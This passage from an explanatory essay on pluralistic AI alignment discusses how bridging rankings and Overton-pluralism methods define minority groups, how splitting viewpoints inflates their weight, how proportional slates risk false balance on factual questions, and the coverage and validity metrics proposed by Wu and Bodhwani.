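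These predicted votes affect all the results, and no platform showed the new rankings to users. It was also easy to count as represented. A participant who agreed with one comment about the right to protest qualified even if none of the eight comments mentioned their main objection. The experiment is good evidence that a bridging feed can include more people without lowering its bridging score much, but weaker evidence that it would include their dissent.

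### Which minorities count

All of these methods must define who counts as a minority. APPA used countries and American demographic groups. These included men and white people, who do not necessarily hold the minority view on any given question. Smaller categories can reveal differences that a national average hides, but each has fewer respondents, so chance differences can look real. As with the groups on Remesh, people who share an objection but are spread across the categories may gain no protection.

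Grouping people by their opinions avoids that problem but creates another. Wu and Bodhwani note that if every viewpoint has equal weight, splitting one viewpoint in two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Opponents of the bypass would count once if an analyst combined their objections, but three times if the analyst listed noise, farmland and cost separately. Researchers have also rarely studied the range of views within particular groups. Of the 70 works Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, four met their criteria for studying Overton pluralism, and all four treated the population as a whole.

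### False balance

Including minority views can mislead readers about how many people hold them. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) considers a slate with one statement for a claim and one against it. If 90 per cent of people accept the claim, the slate represents both sides but makes opinion look evenly divided. To avoid this, the paper gives each opinion space in proportion to its support. An Overton answer could similarly indicate how many people hold each view.

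Proportional space does not solve the problem on factual questions. If 30 per cent of people believed that a vaccine caused an illness that it does not cause, a proportional slate of ten statements would include three for that belief. Under the usual definition of Overton pluralism, quoted by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, an answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The second condition would also admit a popular falsehood.

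Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that an answer includes, and validity, the share of views in the answer that people support or consider defensible. If people hold five views and an answer lists six, four of which match, its coverage is 0.8 and its validity is 0.67. Measuring validity discourages a model from inventing positions to make an answer look balanced. A false belief that many people hold would still count as valid unless the people who decide what is defensible also examine the evidence.

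A developer therefore has to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values before applying any of these objectives. On the vaccine question, a model could then report the false belief without endorsing it. Cross-group approval offers some protection against false balance here, because people who reject the claim would mark down a text that endorsed it. But believers could also mark down a correction.
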